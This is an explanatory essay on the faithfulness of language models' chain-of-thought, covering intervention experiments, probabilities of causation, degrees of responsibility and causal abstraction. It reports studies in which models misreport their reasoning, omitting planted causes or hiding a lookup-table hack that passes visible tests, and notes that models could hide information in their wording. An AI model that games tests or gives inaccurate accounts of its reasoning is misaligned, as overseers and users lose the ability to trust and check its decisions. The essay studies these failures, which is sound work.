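# Degrees of faithfulness: how far an AI model's answer depends on its stated reasoning

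## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text a small piece at a time. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, the model calculates which piece should come next, adds it, and repeats the calculation on everything written so far. Many models write out some working before they answer, and researchers call this working a reasoning trace or a chain of thought.

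*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds up the three lengths. Then it gives its answer, 30 cm.

Researchers first obtained reasoning traces by telling models to think step by step, but developers have since trained models to write them unprompted. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, letting models spend more computing power on intermediate steps brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that made the technique popular,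 used "reasoning" to mean producing intermediate text before a solution. Whether that text led the model to its answer is a separate, empirical question.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces the people who read it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) stresses the distinction because many researchers were conflating the two. It describes a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it doesn't raise the doubts that a clumsy one would. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the prediction was actually based on the defendant's postcode.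 The judge would then approve a reason that played no part in the prediction, and would not think to look for the real one.

Correctness is a third property. If a model reasons badly, a faithful explanation will contain the mistakes, so Barez and colleagues do not strictly require the steps of a faithful trace to be sound. A right answer can also follow a trace that does not account for it. In their example, a model calculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm, never corrects the figure, and later adds 13 cm to the other two sides. The perimeter is right, but following the written steps would give a different number.

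These distinctions limit how anyone can test for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people to rate explanations, because raters would need to know how the model works, and if they knew that, they would not need an explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against known correct answers, because an explanation should account for the model's errors too.

Usefulness is no better as a test of faithfulness. They describe a fictional system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights appear with right answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system decided.

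### Two routes from prompt to answer

For a reasoning trace, the process in question has a simple outline. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw it with three items and two routes:

- prompt → trace → answer
- prompt → answer

On the upper route, the prompt shapes the trace and the trace shapes the answer. The lower route is a shortcut by which something in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the trace. This is possible because the model still has the prompt as input when it computes its answer.

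A language model's design does not determine whether its answer depends on its reasoning trace. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that a model is reasoning if only the trace affects the answer, a pattern they call a causal chain. They say that it is explaining if the prompt produces both the trace and the answer, and the trace has no effect on the answer. The trace then justifies an answer already reached by other means, which is known as post-hoc rationalisation. A model can also do both at once. In *Correlation or Causation*, a later study of newer models, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) conclude that a model's real behaviour is "most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining", so faithfulness may be a matter of degree.

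*CASE* (2026) adopts the strictest definition that the diagram allows, under which a trace is faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the trace. Closing the shortcut from prompt to answer is hard because a model reading back its own trace uses internal numerical states as well as the visible words. It computed those states from the prompt as well as the trace, so they can carry information from the prompt that doesn't appear in the trace's wording.

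### Why reading a trace is not enough

To find out which route is at work, researchers use interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. Bao and colleagues write the effect of the trace on the answer as

E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

Here Z is the prompt, X is the trace, and Y is whether the answer is right. do(X) means the experimenter sets the trace instead of leaving it as the model wrote it. The formula gives the difference in average accuracy with and without the change, for the same prompts. If that difference is reliably above or below zero, the answer depends on the trace.

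They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, by replacing numbers in its traces with random digits. On school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. When adding long numbers, the model wrote out its work digit by digit, but replacing those digits made almost no difference. Accuracy went from 78.2% to 76.4%, which is not a statistically significant drop. The researchers then left the trace alone and added a line to the prompt suggesting a wrong answer. Accuracy on addition fell to 22.8%, while accuracy on the word problems did not change.

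The result does not hold for every later model. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long thinking section followed by a shorter set of steps. Randomising the steps cut its accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%, but randomising the thinking section while keeping the steps fixed left accuracy at 99.4%.

An experiment that edits a model's reasoning needs a control, because an edit may change the answer merely by making the text strange. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to include a control. The experimenter changes one intermediate value, and a separate program computes the answer that should result. If the model gives that answer, it has followed the change. In a parallel control run, the experimenter makes an edit that preserves the meaning and so should not change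 the answer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo used its written steps on the word problems and ignored them on addition, but nobody could have learned this from the traces alone. The same text could come from a model that derives its answer from the steps or from one that takes its answer straight from the prompt. Jia and colleagues make the general point that a transcript can show that a trace contains enough information to determine the answer, but showing that the model used the trace requires changing it.

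There is also direct evidence that readers are bad at telling which steps in a model's reasoning affect later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people 50 questions about traces from two models solving easy arithmetic problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and participants had to identify which of the four, when removed, made the model write a different target sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Taking more time did not help.

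One example from the experiment shows why the task is so hard. For the target sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," the earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious choice, a sentence giving the length of the sprints. Part of the explanation may be that the prompt also gives the length, so the model didn't need the sentence that repeats it. The experiment covers only simple problems, and it tests links between sentences rather than between the trace and the final answer. Still, the task was hard even though an educated adult could follow every step of these problems.

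Asking a model why it gave an answer can't replace intervening on its reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then planted a sentence in the reasoning trace rejecting that item out of hatred for humans. Across 50 such lists, the share of answers containing the expected item fell from over 99% to between 8% and 26%, depending on the model. When asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the planted reason in only 1% to 18% of replies. They mostly gave more respectable reasons, such as aiming for a diversity of fields. The experiment shows that answers can follow a trace, but not that they follow the sentences a model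 would have written by itself. It does establish that the planted sentence changed these answers, which the models' own accounts usually left out.

### Two questions under one word

Researchers use "faithful" in two senses. It can mean that the answer depends on the trace, or that the trace describes what the answer depended on. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) use "explanatory" faithfulness to mean that an explanation reflects how the model decided, and "causal" faithfulness to mean that the answer must also depend on the explanation. They recommend measuring the two separately, since either can hold without the other.

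In one case from their own experiments, a model's explanation reported what had changed its answer, although the answer did not depend on the explanation. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, read that four horses were pulling a carriage, and had to say whether this made it true, false or uncertain that the horses were scrawny. It gave "uncertain" a probability of 75%. When the researchers inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the probability of "false" rose from 24% to 94%. The model then explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. It wrote this explanation after its answer, so the answer cannot have depended on it, but the explanation does name the inserted word. A single case proves little, because an explanation that repeated the whole input would also contain the word.

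The triangle can illustrate dependence without report. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the prompt that says the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model works through the problem as before, copies 32 into its last step, and answers 32, without ever mentioning the line in the prompt. The model may well have taken its answer from the last step, in which case changing the 32 there to 30 would change the answer. The answer would then depend on the trace, even though the trace would not show where the number came from. It therefore seems too quick to treat this as a failure of dependence, as Barez and colleagues do on the grounds that the written steps were not the real reason for the answer.

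Siegel and colleagues raise a more worrying version, in which a model comes to use words differently from how people ordinarily do, or even to hide information in them. The model's answers could depend entirely on reasoning written this way, yet a human reader would learn little from it.

If a model's answer does not depend on its trace, checking the steps for flaws cannot show how the model decided. Even when the answer does depend on the trace, a reviewer may find no fault in any step and still miss the real basis for the decision, because the trace left it out. Barez and colleagues therefore require that the answer depend on the trace and that the trace identify the factors that mattered and how they led to the answer. The trace need not describe every internal computation.

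### How much research relies on traces

The question is practical because researchers already treat traces as faithful in their work. To estimate how often this happens, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025.

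GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the papers into five levels. Papers at the lowest level make no claim that traces make a model interpretable. Papers at the second level use such language only as framing, and those at the third show traces to people as explanations but build nothing on them. In the top two levels, a method, or an argument about safety or deployment, relies on the trace as an account of the model's computation. GPT-4o's instructions included a test for classifying papers: which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces do not reflect the computation? GPT-4o saw only excerpts from each paper, up to 12,000 characters in total, taken from sections such as the abstract and conclusion and from around sentences with words like "interpretability". Papers with no such words went straight to the lowest level.

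The top two levels accounted for 21.7% of the papers. In 18.6% of papers, a method depended on the trace, and in 3.1%, a safety or deployment argument did. The combined share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37). In law and finance, it was 3 of 13. The medical work includes systems that make a diagnosis and write out the steps behind it, and their developers present them as more transparent for that reason.

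The overall figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80% of them. GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the researcher did not. That is a large share of the roughly 22 it would have put there if the sample resembled the full set. Most of the disputed papers used traces inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the traces explained anything. The researchers also ran automated and manual checks on the three high-stakes fields, but few of the papers are in those fields.

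## What it means to depend on something in part

GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers depended heavily on its reasoning trace for word problems and hardly at all for addition, so across the two tasks they depended on it in part. But partial dependence can take several forms, and two models with the same average dependence can differ in ways that matter to anyone checking their decisions.

One thing depends counterfactually on another if the first would have been different had the second been different. Suppose a model refuses a loan application, and its reasoning trace contains the sentence "The applicant has missed three payments." If the model would have approved the loan without that sentence in the trace, the refusal depends counterfactually on the sentence.

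### Necessary and sufficient causes

Counterfactual dependence is about whether a cause was necessary, so that the effect would not have happened without it. A cause can also be sufficient, meaning enough to bring the effect about. The philosophers Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, illustrate the difference with a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen was necessary but nowhere near sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. The lightning came much closer to being sufficient, but it was less necessary than the oxygen because a careless smoker nearby might have started a fire anyway.

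Both properties can be expressed as probabilities. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses three definitions that Pearl published in 1999. In the loan example, X is true if the trace contains the sentence about missed payments, and Y is true if the model refuses the loan. Yₓ is what Y would be with the sentence in the trace, and Yₓ′ is what Y would be without it.

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Yₓ′ = false | X = true, Y = true). Among refusals with the sentence in the trace, this is the share that would not have happened without it.
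- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Yₓ = true | X = false, Y = false). Among approvals without the sentence, this is the share that would have been refusals with it.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Yₓ = true and Yₓ′ = false). Among all applications, this is the share that the model would refuse with the sentence and approve without it.

Average results usually don't determine these numbers exactly. Suppose a researcher inserts the sentence into a random half of the traces, and the model refuses 90% of applications with the sentence and 30% without it. By Tian and Pearl's formulas, PNS is then between 60% and 70%, PN between 67% and 78%, and PS between 86% and 100%. The formulas give ranges because the sentence might turn a few refusals into approvals, which the averages would not show. If that never happens, the true value is the lower figure in each range.

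The average effect can be zero even when every decision depends on the sentence. This would happen if the model refused half of the applications with the sentence and the other half without it. Removing the sentence would then change every decision, half in each direction.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from the same three definitions and narrows such ranges using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. Language models often allow a more direct test, because a researcher can run a model on the same application with and without the sentence, while a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it.

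### Frequency, strength and coverage

So far, each decision has either depended on the sentence or not. But language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so changing the trace may only make an answer more or less likely. We can therefore measure both the frequency of dependence, which is the share of cases in which the answer depends on the trace, and its strength, which is how much the answer's probability changes in one case when the trace changes.

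Suppose model A depends wholly on its trace in 95% of cases and not at all in the other 5%, while model B depends on its trace with a strength of 0.95 in every case. When a researcher replaces the traces, A's probability of giving its original answer falls from 1 to 0 in 95 cases out of 100 and stays at 1 in the other five. B's probability falls from 1 to 0.05 in all 100. The average fall is 0.95 for both models.

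An auditor should still treat them differently. If A makes 1,000 loan decisions, about 50 of them don't depend on their traces at all, so reading those traces won't explain the decisions. Those 50 may also have something in common. If they all concern applicants from one district, the model could be turning people down for their address while writing sensible-looking traces about income and debt. A small check could easily miss these decisions. An auditor who tested 20 decisions at random would have a 36% chance of finding none of the exceptions, and would need to test 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

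In Model B, every answer depends equally strongly on its reasoning trace, so a close look at a few decisions shows what the others are like.

A researcher could tell A and B apart by running each case several times with a replaced trace. A would keep its answer in the same five cases every time, whereas B's exceptions would fall on different cases in each round. Running each case only once would not separate them, because each answer either changes or stays the same, and about 95 in 100 would change for both models. With B, every applicant faces a small risk of getting an answer that doesn't depend on the stated reasoning, while with A a few applicants are certain to get one.

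The remaining sense of "in part" is coverage, or how much of the process that produced the answer appears in the trace. Barez and colleagues cite research on how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process inside the model worked on the addition itself, while another resembled looking up the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits in the ordinary way and left out the lookup.

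High frequency and strength do not guarantee good coverage, as the unmentioned false line in the triangle problem showed.

### When another route can take over

Counterfactual dependence can miss a cause when either of two causes would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is also perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. The shattering therefore doesn't depend counterfactually on Suzy's throw, although her rock broke the bottle.

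Language models seem to have redundancy of this kind. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answered 12. It might have memorised the fact, applied a procedure for finding square roots, or matched the problem to similar ones in its training data. Other researchers have found that when they block or remove one internal route, another can compensate. They call this the Hydra effect.

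Barez and colleagues conclude that the deleted step had little causal effect on the answer. Deleting the step did make little difference, but this doesn't establish that the step did nothing in the original run. The model may not have used the step at all. It may have used both the step and its memory, as if two rocks had struck the bottle at the same moment. Or it may have used only the step, and relied on memory only after the deletion, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. In that last case, the trace described the original run accurately, even though deleting the step had the same result as deleting one the model never used.

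The loan example has the same problem. The application form presumably records the missed payments, so the model may refuse the loan even without the sentence in its trace. When the same information is available elsewhere, a test that only deletes text will tend to understate how much the model used its trace.

A researcher could also change the step to "144 = 13 × 13" and see whether the model answers 13. If it does, the step can determine the answer, but this would not prove that it did so originally. A more thorough test would disable the other routes inside the model and then delete the step. Barez and colleagues recommend work on models' internal states, but note that it takes a lot of resources and is hard to do on large models. Some of the evidence for parallel routes comes from small models such as Llama 2 7B and may not fully apply to larger ones.

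### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern deal with redundancy by considering what would happen in slightly different circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Further conditions in their definition prevent Billy's throw from also counting as a cause.

They then turn this into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause for an outcome is

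1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended counterfactually on the cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, changing one vote would not change the result. Five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more switch changed the result. N is therefore 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, any one of the six voters in the majority could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of responsibility of 0.

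For a reasoning trace, N would be the number of other routes that someone would have to block before the answer depended on the trace. A trace with no backup would get 1, with one backup 1/2, and with two backups 1/3. If the model used the step "144 = 12 × 12" to reach the answer 12, but memory and pattern-matching could each have produced the same answer, the step would get 1/3. If the model ignored the step, it would get 0. The measure thus distinguishes these two cases, which look identical when researchers only delete the step.

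Chockler and Halpern observe that in a system built to survive faults, no component should have a high degree of responsibility. An auditor who relies on traces, however, wants the trace to have a high degree of responsibility for the answer. Backups make a model more robust, but they also let it reach the same answer whatever the trace contains, which makes the trace a weaker check.

The number is hard to calculate and easy to misread. Working out N requires a causal model of the system, including the routes that do not appear in the text. The result also depends on how that causal model is constructed. In a simple causal model of the bottle example, Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed one that records whose rock hit, her throw gets 1, unless one rules out the scenario in which Billy throws accurately and somehow misses. The same ambiguity arises with traces.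 Suppose a trace states an intermediate result in three places, any one of which is enough for the AI model to finish the problem, and the AI model has no other way to reach the answer. Each of the three sentences gets 1/3, but the trace as a whole gets 1.

The formula also does not measure the size of a cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, which can be split between the candidates, and another controls one. If both back the winner, the voter with one vote still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Halpern suggests several repairs, such as giving causes different weights or counting how many changes would make a cause decisive, and leaves open which is best for a given purpose.

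When nobody knows which description of the system is true, one can average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame when the probabilities reflect what a person believed before acting. An auditor could use the same calculation. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the trace played no part in the decision, that it had one backup, and that it was the only route. The expected degree of responsibility is then (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2. An auditor who was certain that the trace had one backup would also get 1/2, so the figure doesn't distinguish knowledge of how the decision was made from uncertainty about it.

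### Why causes cannot always be given shares

The degrees of responsibility for an outcome need not add up to 1, so a degree of 1/6 is not a share of the credit. In the 11–0 election the voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election the majority's add up to 6. Halpern's version of the forest fire has two causes, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Each has a degree of 1/2 if either is enough to start the fire, but if the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each has a degree of 1, for a total of 2.

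Shares make sense when causes simply add up. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, describes a tank that needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven gallons and Timmy pours in three, so it is natural to credit Suzy with 70% of the water. Causes that interact cannot be divided up this way. Take a biased remark in the prompt and a step in the trace, both of which make a model more likely to refuse a loan:

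| What is present | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| The remark only | 30% |
| The step only | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

Together, the remark and the step raise the probability by 80 percentage points. The step contributes 20 of those points (a quarter) if we add it first, and 60 (three quarters) if we add it after the remark. Neither order is more correct, because 40 of the 80 points appear only when the remark and the step are both present. Splitting those 40 points evenly would give each cause half of the total, but this would be a convention, not an experimental result. Researchers face the same choice when they divide an effect into a direct part, which bypasses the trace, and an indirect part, which passes through it.

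Coverage is therefore the hardest of the three senses to express as a percentage. Saying that a trace contains 75% of a decision's causes means little without the rule used to divide them. Listing the factors that the trace leaves out, and what happens to the answer when each one changes, would often be more informative.

### Do causes come in degrees at all?

Some philosophers think the problem goes beyond measurement. In *More of a Cause?* (2020), Sartorio argues that causes only appear to come in degrees. Her summary of the argument, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, illustrates it with a recipe. A bean dish contains a lot of black beans, which any other beans could have replaced, and a little cilantro, which nothing can replace. The beans contribute more if we go by how close each ingredient comes to being sufficient, and the cilantro contributes more if we go by how close each comes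 to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between the two criteria, and concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more overall.

Demirtas considers this conclusion premature. Utilitarians and followers of Kant sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. He adds that giving up degrees of causation would be a loss, since historians, doctors and courts regularly ask which of several causes mattered more. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, a direct reply to Sartorio, argues that she has not adequately supported the claim that the appearance can be explained away.

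Demirtas also distinguishes a relative sense of "degree", in which one cause of an outcome counts for more than another, from an absolute sense, in which a single cause has a certain impact in its own right. He knows of no critic who objects specifically to the absolute sense. How strongly an answer depends on its trace is a degree in the absolute sense. The sceptics' arguments apply more to coverage, which requires comparing what is in the trace with what is outside it.

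Baron and colleagues argue further against degrees of causation by asking how much each of them contributed to their own paper. They imagine that one author supplied the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, such as deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. They argue that calling one of these facts the degree of causation would add nothing, because the facts alone are enough for those purposes.

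They also don't think the facts can be merged into one overall ranking of the causes. They rely on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining voters' preferences, treating each way of measuring a contribution as a voter who ranks the causes. A method for combining these rankings should meet some modest requirements. It should work for any set of rankings, and no single measure should always determine the result. If every measure ranks one cause above another, the overall ranking should too. The order of any two causes should depend only on how the measures rank those two against each other. Arrow's theorem implies that no method can meet all these requirements. The theorem assumes that the measures supply only rankings, so someone with numerical scores on a common scale could still take a weighted average. But the scores wouldn't determine the weights, so the disagreement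 would then be about which weights to use.

*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026), the most recent defence of degrees, accepts that there may be no unique measure but argues that degrees are useful anyway. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped could list dozens of contributing causes, and needs to know which contributed most in order to prevent another drop.

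Illari and colleagues also draw on psychology. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who give a cause a middling rating may only be unsure whether it was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues reply that the study cited for this view included people who were completely confident that something was a weak cause. In other experiments, people rated members of a team in a cooking contest where one high score was enough to win. They rated each of three high scorers lower than a lone high scorer, and a model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings closely. The findings concern how people judge causes, and Illari and colleagues take no position on whether causation itself has degrees.

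The two sides disagree less about reasoning traces than their papers' titles suggest. Baron and colleagues accept that necessity, sufficiency and probability come in degrees, and Illari and colleagues accept that these three measures can rank the same causes differently. Baron and colleagues also limit their objection to single events. They find it plausible that, across a population, smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. So they could accept that one model's answers generally depend on its traces more than another's do, but they would object to the claim that a particular refusal was 80% due to the trace. An auditor could avoid the dispute by reporting the result behind that figure, for instance that replacing the trace lowered the probability of refusal from 90% to 10%.

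## Is faithfulness all-or-nothing?

When an answer depends only partly on its reasoning trace, some researchers call the trace partly faithful and others call it unfaithful. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to label each step of a trace faithful, unfaithful or uncertain, and to give the whole trace a "Yes" only if every step is faithful. A trace with one unfaithful step in fifty therefore gets the same verdict as a trace with fifty unfaithful steps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) instead defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation accurately represents a model's true reasoning.

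### The argument for grading

The graded definition goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg. In 2020 they observed that researchers usually tested a method of explanation by looking for a counterexample, and declared the method unfaithful once they found one. One technique was to train a second model that made the same predictions as the first but came with different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg expected such tests to go on producing the same negative result, for the following reasons:

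1. An explanation approximates the process behind an answer, so it loses information.
2. There will therefore be inputs for which the explanation and the process diverge.
3. Under an all-or-nothing standard, one such input makes the whole method unfaithful.
4. Every method is therefore unfaithful, and the standard cannot separate better methods from worse ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They argue that because explanations lose information, they will sometimes misrepresent how a model reached its answer. By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more possible processes than explanations, at least two processes must share an explanation. For example, if a model can reach its answers by 1,000 different processes but its explanations take only 100 forms, at least one form must cover ten or more processes.

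Jacovi and Goldberg suggest two ways to grade faithfulness. The first is to grade it by model and task. A method might be faithful enough for judging whether film reviews are positive, but not for answering questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern, since its traces mattered for word problems but hardly at all for addition. The second is to grade it by region of input, meaning a group of similar inputs or a single one. A lender might find that its model's traces are reliable for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed, and use them only for the first group. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact definitions for others to work out.

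Their argument is about methods, so it does not rule out an all-or-nothing verdict on a single trace. A method that fails on some inputs may still produce many explanations that are entirely faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) asks for a separate verdict on each trace. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic problems, sets a much stricter standard. It counts a model as perfectly faithful only if the model reasons step by step on every prompt, with probability 1.

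An all-or-nothing standard can also be too lenient to separate good traces from bad ones. The same study describes a weaker standard, under which a trace is faithful if its reasoning step and its solution both match the correct ones. Many traces would pass, including some that rationalise an answer the model had reached by other means.

### Leaving out detail without being wrong

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that an explanation diverges from a process because it leaves out information about it. One explanation can be true of many different processes. For example, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red might peck at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was red" leaves out the shade, but it is a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was crimson", which wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

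Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, who discuss the bird example, give a mathematical account of when a less detailed description is exactly right. They compare a detailed causal model of a system, L, with a simpler one, H. A translation τ converts states of L into states of H, and a translation ω converts interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

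τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

We can change the detailed system and translate the result into the simple description, or translate the change first and apply it to the simple description, and get the same result. Assembly code, a programming language whose instructions closely match the processor's own, has this relationship to computer hardware. It leaves out what happens to individual bits of memory but describes the process precisely.

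Geiger and colleagues also analyze a small neural network whose task is to take two pairs of shapes and answer True if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. The network has eight input units, 24 intermediate units and two output units. The researchers matched each of the algorithm's two intermediate results to a group of four units.

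The match between the network and the algorithm was tested by copying values from one run of the network into another. For example, if the input is triangle–triangle and triangle–square, the answer is False because the first pair matches and the second does not. The network is then run on an input whose first pair is square–triangle, and the four units for the first pair are copied from that run into the original one. If those units hold the result for the first pair, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched and answer True, which it does. The network and the algorithm agree in all such tests, including the 531,441 that replace both intermediate results, even though the algorithm leaves out almost everything about the network's internal numbers.

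An explanation can therefore leave out information and still be exactly right, so Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion does not follow by logic alone, though it may be true in practice. Geiger and colleagues built this network by hand to carry out the algorithm. Researchers have also found the algorithm in a network trained on the same task, but only after mathematically rotating its internal values. They could not see it by looking at the network's weights. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the realistic aim for large language models is an approximate abstraction, which can still be faithful enough for a genuine explanation.

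Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, because they regard the exact version as too rigid to be useful in practice. Their example is a system that adds whole numbers, described by a simpler one that adds only multiples of ten. The translation between them rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 23 + 45, the description gives 20 + 40 = 60, which is right, because the true sum of 68 also rounds down to 60. For 27 + 45, it gives 60 again, but the true sum of 72 rounds down to 70. The description is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

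The example also shows that a degree of faithfulness depends heavily on how we measure it. The same description has an average error of 4.5, a maximum error of 10, and a 55% chance of being exactly right. The description is always right when both numbers end in a digit from 0 to 4, which is the kind of reliable region Jacovi and Goldberg meant. Anyone who reports a single figure has to choose how to measure the gap between two results, which cases to include and how often to assume each occurs, and whether to take an average, a maximum or something else.

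### Running the trace as a program

Some systems nearly meet the all-or-nothing standard by design. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), a language model translates a question into a chain of steps that includes computer code or another formal language. A separate program, called a solver, then runs the chain to get the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) does something similar for logic puzzles. The solver works only from the formal steps, so the question can affect the answer only through them.

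When a model translates a problem and a solver derives the answer from the translation, *Logic-LM* describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition seems to be about correctness more than faithfulness. If the model translates a puzzle wrongly, the solver still derives its answer from that translation, and anyone reading the translation can see where the answer came from.

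But the guarantee covers only the solver's part of the process. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does not claim that the translation stage is interpretable. For example, a lender's model might write a program that refuses any applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income. The program would fully show how a refusal followed from that limit, but not why the model chose it. If the model had set a lower limit for applicants from one district, someone who read only one applicant's program would not know.

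In the extreme case, the program contains no reasoning. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, examined programs that five models from 2023 and 2024 wrote to solve maths problems. They sorted the programs with an automatic classifier that agreed with human labels 81% of the time. On the easier of two problem sets, 16% of the programs by StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, returned a result without any steps leading to it. Changing the number in such a program would change the answer, so the answer depends completely on the program. But the program doesn't explain the answer, because the model had already settled on the number.

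Other programs tried every possible value until one worked. These made up 20% of GPT-4's programs and 26% of Llama 3.1's. Al-Khalili and colleagues group them with the programs that only return a result, because neither kind uses a mathematical rule. But the two kinds are very different in faithfulness, because a program that tries every value shows exactly how the system found its answer.

A model can also write a trace alongside a program, and the trace may omit what the program does. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to write code, and rewarded it for passing visible tests. Many solutions were lookup tables that returned the expected outputs for those tests and failed on hidden ones. After ordinary training, the trace often contained only generic remarks about debugging, so a reader would have to look at the code to find the table. Three modified training methods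 led the model to mention the table more often, though they did not necessarily stop it from using one.

Contrary to the last step of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, an all-or-nothing standard can separate some systems from others. Systems with executable traces, in which the model writes a program that is then run to produce the answer, can pass it. But they pass only because the process to be explained is much smaller, running from the program to the answer. Explaining why the model wrote that program would still require explaining a language model.

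### What the strict standard requires

Barez and colleagues defend a demanding standard for reasoning traces. They define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, so they accept that it may leave things out. They set four requirements, which they call jointly necessary:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step does not belong in the explanation.
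- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the reasoning. This excludes post-hoc rationalisations, however logical their steps.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the steps follow the right standards for the subject, such as the rules of logic or the law.

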